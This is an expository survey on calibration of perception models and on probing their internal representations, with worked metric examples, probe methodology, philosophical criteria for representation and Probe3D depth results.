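# Whether learned perception representations in AI systems support calibrated reports about the world

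## What is a calibrated report about the world?

A perception model is a computer program, now almost always a neural network, that computes something useful from raw measurements such as the pixels of a photograph, a radar sweep or the trace of a heart monitor. In between, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. These numbers result from training, and nobody chooses them. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network over many examples until it does one particular job well enough, such as naming the object in a picture or matching a picture to its caption.

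People often want more from these systems than that one job. A doctor would like to know whether the shadow on a scan is a tumour, and how far to trust the answer. The numbers inside the network may or may not support such answers, and testing this requires a standard for a good answer. The usual standard is calibration, which comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain.

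### From the street to the sentence

A camera on an approaching car records a woman stepping off the kerb between two parked vans at dusk. The system's *encoder*, which turns an image or a sensor reading into a vector of activations, computes perhaps a thousand numbers from the pixels. That vector is the *representation* of the image, and none of its entries carries a label such as "pedestrian". A *readout* is any function that turns a representation into a statement or a probability. A simple readout multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, adds up the products and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Here the result is 0.8, and the system prints "there is a pedestrian, 80%". This is a *report*, meaning a statement about the world that the system itself produces.

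Each step on this route loses information. The image does not show what stands behind the vans, and the encoder keeps only part of what the image shows. If two scenes have the same representation, a readout has to give both the same probability, however different the streets are.

Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that all probabilities arise when someone builds an abstraction of a situation and applies a function to it. In one of his examples, doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably by placing her among women with a particular gene mutation and looking up the frequency in that group. Doctors who grouped patients differently could have given her a different number. In a perception system, the encoder builds the abstraction and the readout is the function. The 80% therefore belongs to this camera,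 encoder and readout taken together, and not to the street, where the woman is in fact present. A second car with another encoder could put the chance at 30% and also be calibrated. Gopalan and Hu (2025) make the same point about rain forecasts in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. Two different forecasts don't contradict each other, because they are averages over different groups of days.

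Many recent systems do the last step in language. A *vision-language model* (VLM) is a language model that receives the output of an image encoder and answers in text. Its readout is, in effect, the entire language model. A user can ask a VLM whether anyone is on the road, and then how sure it is. A reply such as "I am 80% sure" is a *self-report*, a statement the system produces about its own internal state.

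### A score that triggers the brakes

Suppose that engineers built the network for emergency braking. The readout gives a class score for "pedestrian", and the car brakes whenever the score exceeds 0.5. If the engineers squared every score and moved the threshold to 0.25, the car would brake at exactly the same moments, even though a score of 0.8 would become 0.64. For this task, all that matters about the score is whether it exceeds the threshold, so the output is good if the braking is good.

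A report makes a claim that can be true or false, and it can serve purposes that the system was not trained for. A city planner might use reports to count the scenes with people in them, while a second safety system might use them to identify when the camera's detections are uncertain. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the second use as its opening example. If a self-driving car's detection network cannot confidently predict whether an obstruction is present, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. This rule works only if the network makes more errors when its confidence is low.

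A probability is useful to people with different needs, whereas a fixed action would serve only one user. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught without one has a loss of 0.9, so the best policy is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone planning a garden party or deciding whether to turn off the sprinklers has different losses and hence a different threshold, but can use the same forecast. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves more generally that a user who wants the best average outcome needs only the probabilities of the possible states of the world given an observation. (A user who wants a guaranteed minimum needs a set of states that very likely contains the true one.) A bare braking signal fixes one set of losses in advance and discards the information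 that other users would need.

A class score may turn out to be a good probability, but that takes a measurement to establish. Engineers usually train classifiers with negative log likelihood, a loss that, as Guo and colleagues note, reaches its minimum in expectation only when the network's output matches the true conditional probabilities. But training uses a finite set of examples, and once the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. Guo and colleagues found large networks that were far more confident than accurate.

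### Measuring calibration

Calibration in its exact form is a condition on every probability $p$ that the system states:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{stated } p) = p.$$

Of the statements to which the system gives 80%, 80% are true. No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, because a system may state thousands of slightly different probabilities, each of them once. The common remedy is to sort the statements into bins, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and to compare the average stated probability with the share of true statements in each. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of statements in the bin:

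$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share true in bin } m - \text{average stated probability in bin } m\,\bigr|.$$

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, with $y_i = 1$ if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

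A lower Brier score is better, and a system that always assigns a probability of 50% scores 0.25. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) list among the score's advantages that it doesn't require bins, since the choice of bins can change an ECE and small test sets make it unstable. But the Brier score measures more than calibration, as the decomposition below shows.

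A confidence score can also be useful without being on the right scale at all, provided that it ranks true statements above false ones. This property is *discrimination*. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen wrong one. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, use the standard convention of half credit for ties:

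$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac12 P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Squaring all the scores changes nothing, as with the brakes.

### Three systems look at 1,000 images

Suppose 100 of 1,000 street images show a pedestrian. System A reports a 10% chance of a pedestrian for every image. System B reports 80% for 100 of the images, and 80 of those show a pedestrian. For the other 900 it reports 2.2% (rounded from 20/900), and 20 of those show one. System C sorts the images into the same two groups as B but reports 99% where B reports 80%.

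| | Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% always | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| System B | 80% or 2.2% | 0 | 0.036 | 0.89 |
| System C | 99% or 2.2% | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.89 |

Systems A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but they differ in how useful they are for deciding when to brake. Suppose a needless stop carries a penalty of 1 and a failure to brake for a pedestrian carries a penalty of 20. Braking then has the lower expected penalty whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1 in 21, a little under 5%. A car that relies on System A brakes at every image and makes 900 needless stops, for a total penalty of 900. With System B, it brakes on 100 images, stops needlessly on 20 and misses 20 pedestrians, for a total of 420. Because both systems are calibrated, the owner could have predicted these totals correctly beforehand. In Höltgen's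 words, "It tells you how many events will occur, without telling you which ones." System A gives the correct number of pedestrians, 100, but doesn't help identify which images contain them.

The Brier score registers this difference, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts that account for it. The derivation takes a few lines, here in the form that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives it. Let the system state $p_k$ on a share $w_k$ of the images, let $q_k$ be the frequency of pedestrians among those images, and let $\bar y$ be the frequency overall. The expected squared error for images in group $k$ is

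$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

The first term on the right is the penalty for stating the wrong number. The other is the variance that remains inside the group, which no choice of number can remove. Averaged over the groups, this leftover variance equals the total variance $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the variance between groups, so that

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

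Reliability is the average of $(p_k-q_k)^2$ over the groups, each weighted by its share $w_k$. Despite its name, it measures error, so a calibrated system has a reliability of zero. Resolution, the average of $(q_k-\bar y)^2$ with the same weights, measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the base rate. Uncertainty is the total variance $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, which depends only on the world and is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for all three systems. System A has one group, whose frequency is the base rate, so its resolution is zero and its score is 0.09. System B's resolution is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0.022 − 0.1)², about 0.054, so its score is about 0.036. System C has the same resolution, but its exaggerated reports add 0.1 × (0.99 − 0.8)², or roughly 0.004, to its score.

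Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers another way to read these terms, based on replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed when that probability is stated. Reliability is the amount by which this replacement improves the score, and resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated forecast then outperforms a constant forecast of the base rate. System C needs one correction, from 99% to 80%, which turns it into System B. System A needs no correction because it already states the right frequency for its only group.

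System C also exposes a weakness of ECE. A fifth of its "99%" statements are false, an alarming rate in a car, yet its ECE is only 0.019 because 900 easy images dilute the gap between confidence and accuracy on the other 100. When the stakes are high, Guo and colleagues recommend looking at the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.19 for System C.

A subtler fault of ECE appears if System A changes its numbers slightly, to 10.001% on the images with a pedestrian and 9.999% on the rest. The ECE rises from 0 to about 0.18, because the two values fall on either side of a bin boundary and each bin now contains either all pedestrians or none. The AUROC also rises, from 0.5 to 1. The system is now much worse by ECE, but ideal for anyone who can recalibrate it. Gopalan and Hu say that a good measure of calibration should not change sharply in response to such tiny changes, and report that no measure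 yet has all the desired properties.

Researchers compute AUROC for two different rankings. The table ranks images by the probability of a pedestrian, whereas work on confidence usually ranks a system's answers by its confidence in them. System B would answer "pedestrian" 100 times with 80% confidence and "no pedestrian" 900 times with 97.8%. It gets 960 answers right, but the AUROC of its confidence is only 0.71, because half of its 40 errors have the higher confidence. Neither AUROC depends on whether the stated numbers are calibrated. If a system moved to a busier district where half the images show pedestrians, and sorted scenes with and without people as well as before, its AUROC in the table would stay the same, but its calibration could be lost. B's "80%" would then be true about 97% of the time and its "2.2%" about 17% of the time.

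### Where the resolution comes from

A forecaster can become calibrated without any evidence about the world beyond past outcomes. Consider a game in which a forecaster states a probability in each round while an adversary simultaneously picks the outcome. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that the forecaster can become calibrated even if it knows nothing about the adversary. Over $T$ rounds, its total calibration error grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the error per round shrinks towards zero. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) sets out to improve this bound. The forecaster has to randomise because, as *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) recounts, every deterministic rule fails on some sequence of outcomes.

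On a finite test set, the uninformative forecaster can get a lower calibration error than an informative one. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider events whose true probabilities lie between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who states each true probability exactly gets an ECE of at least one third when it is computed without bins, because each forecast value occurs only once and the outcome is always 0 or 1. A forecaster who always says 50% gets an error that approaches zero as the sample grows. Hartline and colleagues prove that on all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing a set of forecasts with their plain average never raises the error. They propose a measure without this defect, but readers of a table of ECEs still need to know what else each system achieved. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025)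 describes the converse case, a forecaster that is almost always certain and right but slightly off on a few days when its forecast is near 50%. This forecaster serves decision-makers better than a perfectly calibrated one that knows only the base rate. The same comparison applies to System C and System A.

Resolution has to come from the representation. Write $Y$ for whether a pedestrian is present, $Z$ for the representation and $f(Z)$ for the number a readout computes from it. Resolution is then the variance of $E[Y \mid f(Z)]$, the frequency of pedestrians given the stated number. This form appears in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026), and it implies a ceiling, because a readout can merge representations but cannot split them:

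$$\text{Var}\bigl(E[Y \mid f(Z)]\bigr) \;\le\; \text{Var}\bigl(E[Y \mid Z]\bigr).$$

Suppose half of the images to which System B assigns 80% were taken in daytime, and 48 in 50 of those contain a pedestrian. The other half were taken at night, and 32 in 50 of those do. B is calibrated over the whole set but wrong about both halves, since the correct figures are 96% for day and 64% for night. If the representation encodes the lighting, a better readout can output those two figures, and the Brier score falls from 0.036 to 0.033. If the encoder has discarded the lighting, and nothing else in the vector distinguishes the two halves, the best estimate any readout can give for these images is 80%.

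System A's behaviour has two possible explanations. Its encoder could produce the same vector for every street, or the vector could separate the streets well while the readout doesn't use it. The output doesn't reveal which. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, describes a real case that resembles the second. He showed food photographs to Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM, and asked it to pick one of four dishes and state its confidence. The average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, from clean photographs to badly degraded ones. On photographs that he had shrunk and enlarged again, the model got 92% right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50. The probability that the model assigned to the words of its own answer had an AUROC of 0.95 on the same photographs. With 100 photographs per condition, that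 comparison rests on eight errors, so the exact values mean little, but the gap recurs in most other conditions. When Ferdous darkened the images severely, accuracy fell to 22%, while stated confidence was still 0.87.

### Four questions

Whether a perception system supports calibrated reports is therefore several questions, and a good result on one of them leaves the others open.

1. Is the information present? The representation has to differ between streets with and without a pedestrian in a way that some readout can exploit. Investigators usually test this with a probe, a small readout that they train themselves on the representations of an encoder whose weights they leave alone.

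2. Is a probability read from it calibrated? A representation may separate the streets well and still yield System C's numbers. Temperature scaling, which rescales a network's confidence with a single fitted constant, can repair some of this, at least until the system meets data unlike the data used for the repair.

3. Does the system's own answer use it? A probe may give 80% for a pedestrian on the output of a VLM's image encoder while the VLM itself writes that the road is clear. The probe's success then belongs to the investigator, and the report is still false.

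4. Can the system say how reliable its answer is? This asks for a self-report whose number drops on the answers that turn out wrong, and drops by the right amount. In Ferdous's experiment the model's own token probabilities carried much of what such a self-report would need, and the number it stated carried almost none of it.

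## How can one tell what a perception model has represented?

Inspecting a single vector doesn't reveal whether it represents a person in the street, so investigators collect vectors from many street photographs and train a classifier, called a probe, to separate streets with people from streets without. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who brought linear probes to computer vision in 2016, likened them to thermometers measuring the temperature at many places in a network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares probes to craftspeople instead, because the result depends on the probe's own ability as well as on the material. A good score may therefore reflect the encoder, the probe or both.

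### Training a probe

1. Choose a fact about the scene, such as whether a pedestrian is present. The encoder's training need not have involved it.
2. Label some images, say 1,000 street photographs, and set 200 aside for the test. The test images should differ from the others in ways that would expose a shortcut. If the same ten streets appear in both sets, a probe can score well by recognising the streets that are usually crowded. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, guard against shortcuts with synthetic pictures. In their colour task, the held-out images might show squares, triangles and circles when no training image does.
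3. Freeze the encoder, run all the photographs through it and store the activations.
4. Choose which activations to use. A vision transformer, a common kind of encoder, divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each patch at every layer. The investigator picks a layer and pools its vectors into one, either by averaging them or by taking a summary vector (the CLS token) that many of these networks compute.
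5. Train the probe on the 800 remaining vectors and their labels.
6. Measure its accuracy on the 200 test images, or the quality of its probabilities.

For a representation $z$ with 1,024 entries, a linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where training sets the 1,024 weights in $w$ and the constant $b$. A probe with one hidden layer computes

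$$p = \sigma\bigl(v \cdot g(Wz + c) + b\bigr),$$

where $g$ replaces every negative number with zero. If $W$ turns $z$ into 512 intermediate numbers, this probe has about 525,000 adjustable numbers to the linear probe's 1,025. It can respond to combinations of entries that no weighted sum captures.

### A strong probe can do the recognising itself

Let $X$ be the photograph, $Z$ its representation and $Y$ the fact in question. The mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is the average amount by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Since the encoder computes $Z$ from $X$ and nothing else,

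$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X).$$

A representation never holds more information about the scene than the image does. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that a language model's vectors hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, because two different sentences practically never produce the same vectors. Similarly, if every photograph has its own vector, a sufficiently powerful probe could work out which photograph a vector came from and then find the pedestrian on its own. A probe's success alone is therefore weak evidence of what the encoder has represented. In practice, the encoder still loses detail, because some differences between vectors are too small or too tangled for any realistic probe to read.

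Even a linear probe is powerful when images are few. Suppose someone labels the 800 training images by tossing a coin, with $t_i = +1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. A linear probe fits these labels perfectly if its weights satisfy

$$w \cdot z_i = t_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 800.$$

These are 800 linear equations in 1,024 unknowns. If none of the 800 image vectors is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution whatever labels the coin assigned. A linear probe can therefore reach 100% accuracy on the training images under every one of the $2^{800}$ possible labellings, so only its accuracy on held-out images is informative. Adding training images reduces this flexibility slowly. Even with 2,050 images, a linear probe with 1,025 adjustable numbers can fit half of all possible labellings, by a theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965.

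Testing a probe on held-out images helps show whether it has merely memorized its training labels, because random labels can't be predicted on new images. In *To See or To Please* (2026), linear probes trained on random labels for 1,000 hidden states from each of three VLMs averaged about 48% accuracy on held-out data, where guessing gives 50%. Probes trained to separate real images from noise in the same models reached at least 99%.

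### Baselines and control tasks

Accuracy on held-out images can show that a probe hasn't just memorised its training images, but the probe may still have learned to recognise the property itself instead of reading it from the model's representation. Its score therefore needs a baseline, and the simplest is the same kind of probe trained on raw pixels or crude statistics of them. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) examines whether one can tell from a video model's activations that it has seen enough of a clip to answer a question. Probes given only luminance, contrast and motion reached AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.66, and even for the weakest model, the probe on its activations beat this baseline by 0.16. The paper also used elapsed time as a baseline, because a clip that has run for longer has usually shown more.

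An untrained network, with the same architecture as the encoder but random weights, is a more demanding baseline because probes on it often perform surprisingly well. Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier. From the same layer they decoded a large letter and the small letters composing it with more than 60% accuracy each, where chance was 4.3%. Accuracy of 60% on the trained network would therefore not be evidence that training had taught it anything about letters. Test data can also contaminate the untrained baseline. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) leaves ResNet-50 out of its counts because some of that network's layers rely on running statistics of the data, and computing these from the test images would spoil the control.

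Hewitt and Liang's *control task* measures what the probe can do by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

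| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and can memorise almost any assignment of labels to words. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the representation, although it may not have used memorisation on the real task. Selectivity can also show a difference between a trained and an untrained network when their accuracies are close. A linear probe got 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a network with random weights, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the random network. This suggests that the probe on the random network relied more on recognising individual words.

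Control tasks are somewhat less informative when applied to images, because photographs, unlike words, usually don't recur. If each photograph gets its own random label, as in *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), no probe can predict the labels of new photographs, however powerful it is. Poor control accuracy on a validation set then shows that the test has no leaks but reveals little about the probe's capacity. A design closer to Hewitt and Liang's would give each street a random label and test the probe on new photographs of the same streets.

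*Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows a weakness in the control-task design. A new kind of probe scored 74% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests ranked it the most selective. The results conflict because the design assumes that control accuracy depends only on the probe, when it also rises if the representation makes word identity easy to read.

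### Information that a limited reader can use

Pimentel and colleagues reject limiting the capacity of probes. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, a probe's log loss (the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the truth) yields a lower bound, and the best available probe gives the tightest one. They see no difference between a representation that encodes a fact and a probe that has learned to extract it. They accept the awkward consequence that the input itself always scores at least as well as the representation, and say that researchers need a formal definition of *ease* of extraction.

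Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted readouts, for instance all linear probes, and define

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z)$ is the lowest log loss that any readout in the family can reach given $Z$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest it can reach without $Z$. If the family contains every possible function, their difference is ordinary mutual information. For a restricted family, computation can *create* usable information. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the enemy's plans, but only the plain text is useful to a reader who can't break the code. An encoder does to pixels roughly what decryption does to the message. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends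 the measure to how much a representation adds to a baseline such as pixel statistics. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations, including any bits needed to convey the probe.

Because these measures use log loss, they reward good probabilities as well as right answers. With pedestrians in 10% of images, the uncertainty about each image is 0.47 bits. System B, which gave probabilities of 80% or 2.2%, has a log loss of 0.21 bits and so demonstrates 0.26 bits of information. System C sorted the images identically but gave 99% instead of 80%, and demonstrates only 0.20 bits. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports a more extreme case, using five variants of a VLM and questions with four possible answers. At one position in each network, probes found the answer letter over 25 percentage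 points more often than with random labels. But for three variants, the probe's log loss was worse than that of a baseline that used only each letter's frequency, so the lower bound on information was zero.

### When a probe fails

A fact can be present in a form that the probe can't read. Suppose two entries of the vector, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal frequency and independently of each other, and a pedestrian is present exactly when they are equal. For any linear score $w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + b$, the scores of the two cases with a pedestrian add up to $2b$, and so do the scores of the two cases without. The score therefore can't be positive for the one pair and negative for the other, and the linear probe with the lowest log loss says 50% every time. A probe with two hidden units solves the problem, because

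$$g(z_1 + z_2) + g(-z_1 - z_2) = |z_1 + z_2|$$

is 2 when the entries are equal and 0 when they differ. The vector holds one full bit about the pedestrian, all of it usable with a hidden layer and none of it without. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that strongly nonlinear encodings can have high total information and low usable information.

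A probe may also miss information because it is applied to the wrong part of the model. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision models and 18 datasets. For the encoder DINOv2 on a set of quick drawings, probing the output of the last layer, which is the usual practice, gave 59.6% accuracy, while probing the best combination of layer and component gave 68.0%. They picked the best location by its test accuracy, so the gap is an upper bound on what an investigator could gain by searching. They also averaged over patches throughout, which can obscure where things are in the image. A probe for which side of the van the woman is on might fail on the average but succeed on the separate patch vectors.

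*Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result from a linear probe weak evidence that a property is absent, since it shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point. One remedy is to try a stronger probe. In the small sequence models studied in *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored only 0.560 on one measure and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525, so the restriction to linear probes did not cause the low score. This comparison covers only one kind of nonlinear probe at the layers tested.

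### Decodable, easily decodable, used

Papers that report a successful probe sometimes conflate three claims. A fact is *decodable* if some readout, however complex, recovers it from new images. It is *easily decodable* if a simple readout does so after training on a modest number of labelled examples. The model *uses* it if the model's own output depends on it. An engineer who wants to attach a new pedestrian detector to a frozen encoder needs only a readout that works on new images, and needn't care whether its success is due to the encoder or the probe. But if a VLM writes that the road is clear, we need to know whether that sentence depended on the pedestrian information, which no probe score can show.

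Investigators test whether a network uses a representation by changing the activations and watching the output. In *activation patching*, they run the network on a photograph with a pedestrian and store its activations. They then run it on a photograph of an empty street, replace the activations at a chosen layer and position with the stored ones, and let the run finish. If the answer changes to "pedestrian", the activations at that position influence the answer. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes such swaps between charts, at the patches that contain the plotted dots. *Ablation* removes information instead. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) replaces the activations where probes did best with the average activation over all images and positions. It compares the result with the same replacement at random positions,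 because any damage might lower accuracy a little. A third method, *steering*, adds a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activations. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) applies steering to counting, with random directions as the control.

Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a network uses the information being probed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors of patches containing objects influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe read the count from such patches accurately, but changing them had no effect. The paper suggests that by then the network no longer passes information from the patches to the summary vector. Even perfect probe accuracy does not show where to intervene.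 *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, but intervening on a single layer had the largest effect at layer 5.

One way an intervention can fail is by steering along the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that linear probes fitted by ordinary least squares decode their target but fail intervention tests, in one small network even with exhaustive data. For example, suppose one entry of the vector is a pedestrian signal plus the brightness of the scene, and another is the brightness alone. The best linear probe for the pedestrian signal subtracts the second entry from the first, so steering along its weights also changes the second entry, which has nothing to do with pedestrians. An alternative is to fit the direction on the outcomes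 of interventions.

If a network stores the same fact along several directions, removing one of them may change nothing even though the network uses the fact. *Refit the Probe* therefore argues that ablating a single direction doesn't test whether the network needs the information. Ablation can also make it look as if the network uses information that it doesn't. This happens when no photograph would produce the altered vector, and the output changes because the network has broken down. Even a clean positive result doesn't show whether the model's reports are calibrated.

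### When does a vector represent a pedestrian?

Machine-learning researchers call any internal vector a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science set stricter requirements, which *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns into tests that use probes. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

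- *Information*: the pattern, taken over many inputs, bears information about the property. A probe that succeeds on held-out data shows this.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task. The test is an intervention that makes probes for the property less certain, leaves probes for other properties roughly as they were, and worsens the output in a way that fits the property.
- *Misrepresentation*: it must be possible for a single vector to get the property wrong.

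It matters that the output worsens in a way that fits the information removed. Harding gives an anonymous referee's example of a language model choosing the verb after "the man with the children". If the intervention removes the information that the subject is singular, the probabilities should move from 99% for "is" towards an even split between "is" and "are". If the model switched to "was" instead, that would count as some other kind of damage.

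Investigators can also test for misrepresentation. Suppose a car brakes for a life-size cardboard figure. An investigator shifts the vector until the pedestrian probes correctly output "no", while keeping the outputs of the other probes as steady as possible. If the car then drives on, the original vector misrepresented the street. Some encoders may instead produce the same kind of vector for every dark street, with or without people. Such an encoder misses the woman at the kerb but doesn't misrepresent her, because at night it holds no information about pedestrians that could be wrong.

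Calibration presupposes that a representation can be wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. By that definition, a vector could never carry false information, so it would make no sense to describe it as right 80% of the time. Mutual information allows for error, since a pattern can be informative across many streets and still be wrong about this one.

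No experiment meets Harding's criteria completely, because nobody can check every plausible probe or hold every other property fixed. She treats the evidence as a matter of degree and recommends training several probes for each property. Sometimes the data can't settle which property the vectors represent. For example, if every pedestrian in the photographs is on a zebra crossing, it may be indeterminate whether the vectors represent people or crossings.

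Other philosophers dispute parts of the list. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps requirements similar to information and use, treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes, and adds coherence and uniformity. Coherence requires that the probabilities for related statements fit together. A readout that gives 80% to "there is a pedestrian" and 90% to "there is a pedestrian in a red coat" violates coherence, however accurate it is. Uniformity requires that the same representation work across subjects.

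*Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops the misrepresentation criterion, and objects that Harding's criteria are relative to a task. If engineers attach a braking system and a captioning model to the same encoder, the encoder's vectors may represent pedestrians for one and not the other, which makes explanations less general. But tying representation to a task is useful for judging reports, because evidence that the braking depends on pedestrian information is not evidence that the captions do.

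## What do vision and sensor models encode beyond the task they were trained on?

DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta released in 2023, learned from 142 million unlabelled photographs. It was trained to produce matching vectors for different crops of the same photograph and to fill in the vectors of hidden patches. This training used no distance measurements, yet a readout trained on the frozen encoder can estimate the distance to the surface at each pixel. In photographs of rooms, 93% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. For the same kind of readout on CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, the figure is 52%.

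*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani, Raj and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison across 26 versions of well-known encoders, using a suite of tests now known as Probe3D.

### Depth and surface direction from one photograph

For depth, they divided the range from 0 to 10 metres into 256 bins. The readout gives each bin, with centre $c_k$, a probability $p_k$, and its estimate for the pixel is the average

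$$\hat d = \sum_k p_k c_k .$$

El Banani and colleagues trained the depth readout with labels, on 24,231 images of rooms from the NYUv2 collection, for which a depth camera had measured the true distance $d$. The readout's estimate $\hat d$ counts as right at a pixel if $\max(\hat d/d,\; d/\hat d) < 1.25$. A second readout, also trained with labels, estimates the surface normal, which is the direction the surface faces at a pixel. Both readouts are small convolutional networks that combine vectors from several layers, because the researchers saw no reason to require that an encoder store 3D properties linearly or all in one place.

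| Encoder | Trained to | Depth right | Normal within 11.25° | Points matched, views 0–30° apart | Points matched, views 90–120° apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | match crops, fill in patches | 93.4% | 62.0% | 90.6% | 32.0% |
| DeiT III | name the object | 86.9% | 39.6% | 91.5% | 22.0% |
| StableDiffusion | generate images from text | 82.6% | 58.3% | 91.2% | 11.1% |
| MiDaS | estimate depth | 78.7% | 49.6% | 82.2% | 22.9% |
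| CLIP | match captions | 52.1% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 10.7% |

(The last two columns concern a different test, on photographs of objects, and use the layer at which each encoder has the best average over all angles.)

Every encoder had the same kind of readout and the same labelled rooms, so the readout can't by itself explain the gap between 93% and 52%. With CLIP's vectors, it produced blurry maps that amount to rules of thumb, such as floor pixels being close. CLIP's vectors may still contain distances in a form this readout couldn't extract. Surprisingly, MiDaS's frozen vectors give worse depth estimates than DINOv2's, even though MiDaS is a larger network and was trained to estimate depth.

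Captions rarely mention distances, but they don't seem to fully explain CLIP's low depth score. CLIP training with a convolutional network instead of a vision transformer raised the score to 78.1%, while a vision transformer trained on a different set of captions stayed at 52.5%. El Banani and colleagues suspect the training objective, but conclude that no single factor accounts for the gap. They compared existing encoders trained on different data with different recipes, so they couldn't isolate causes.

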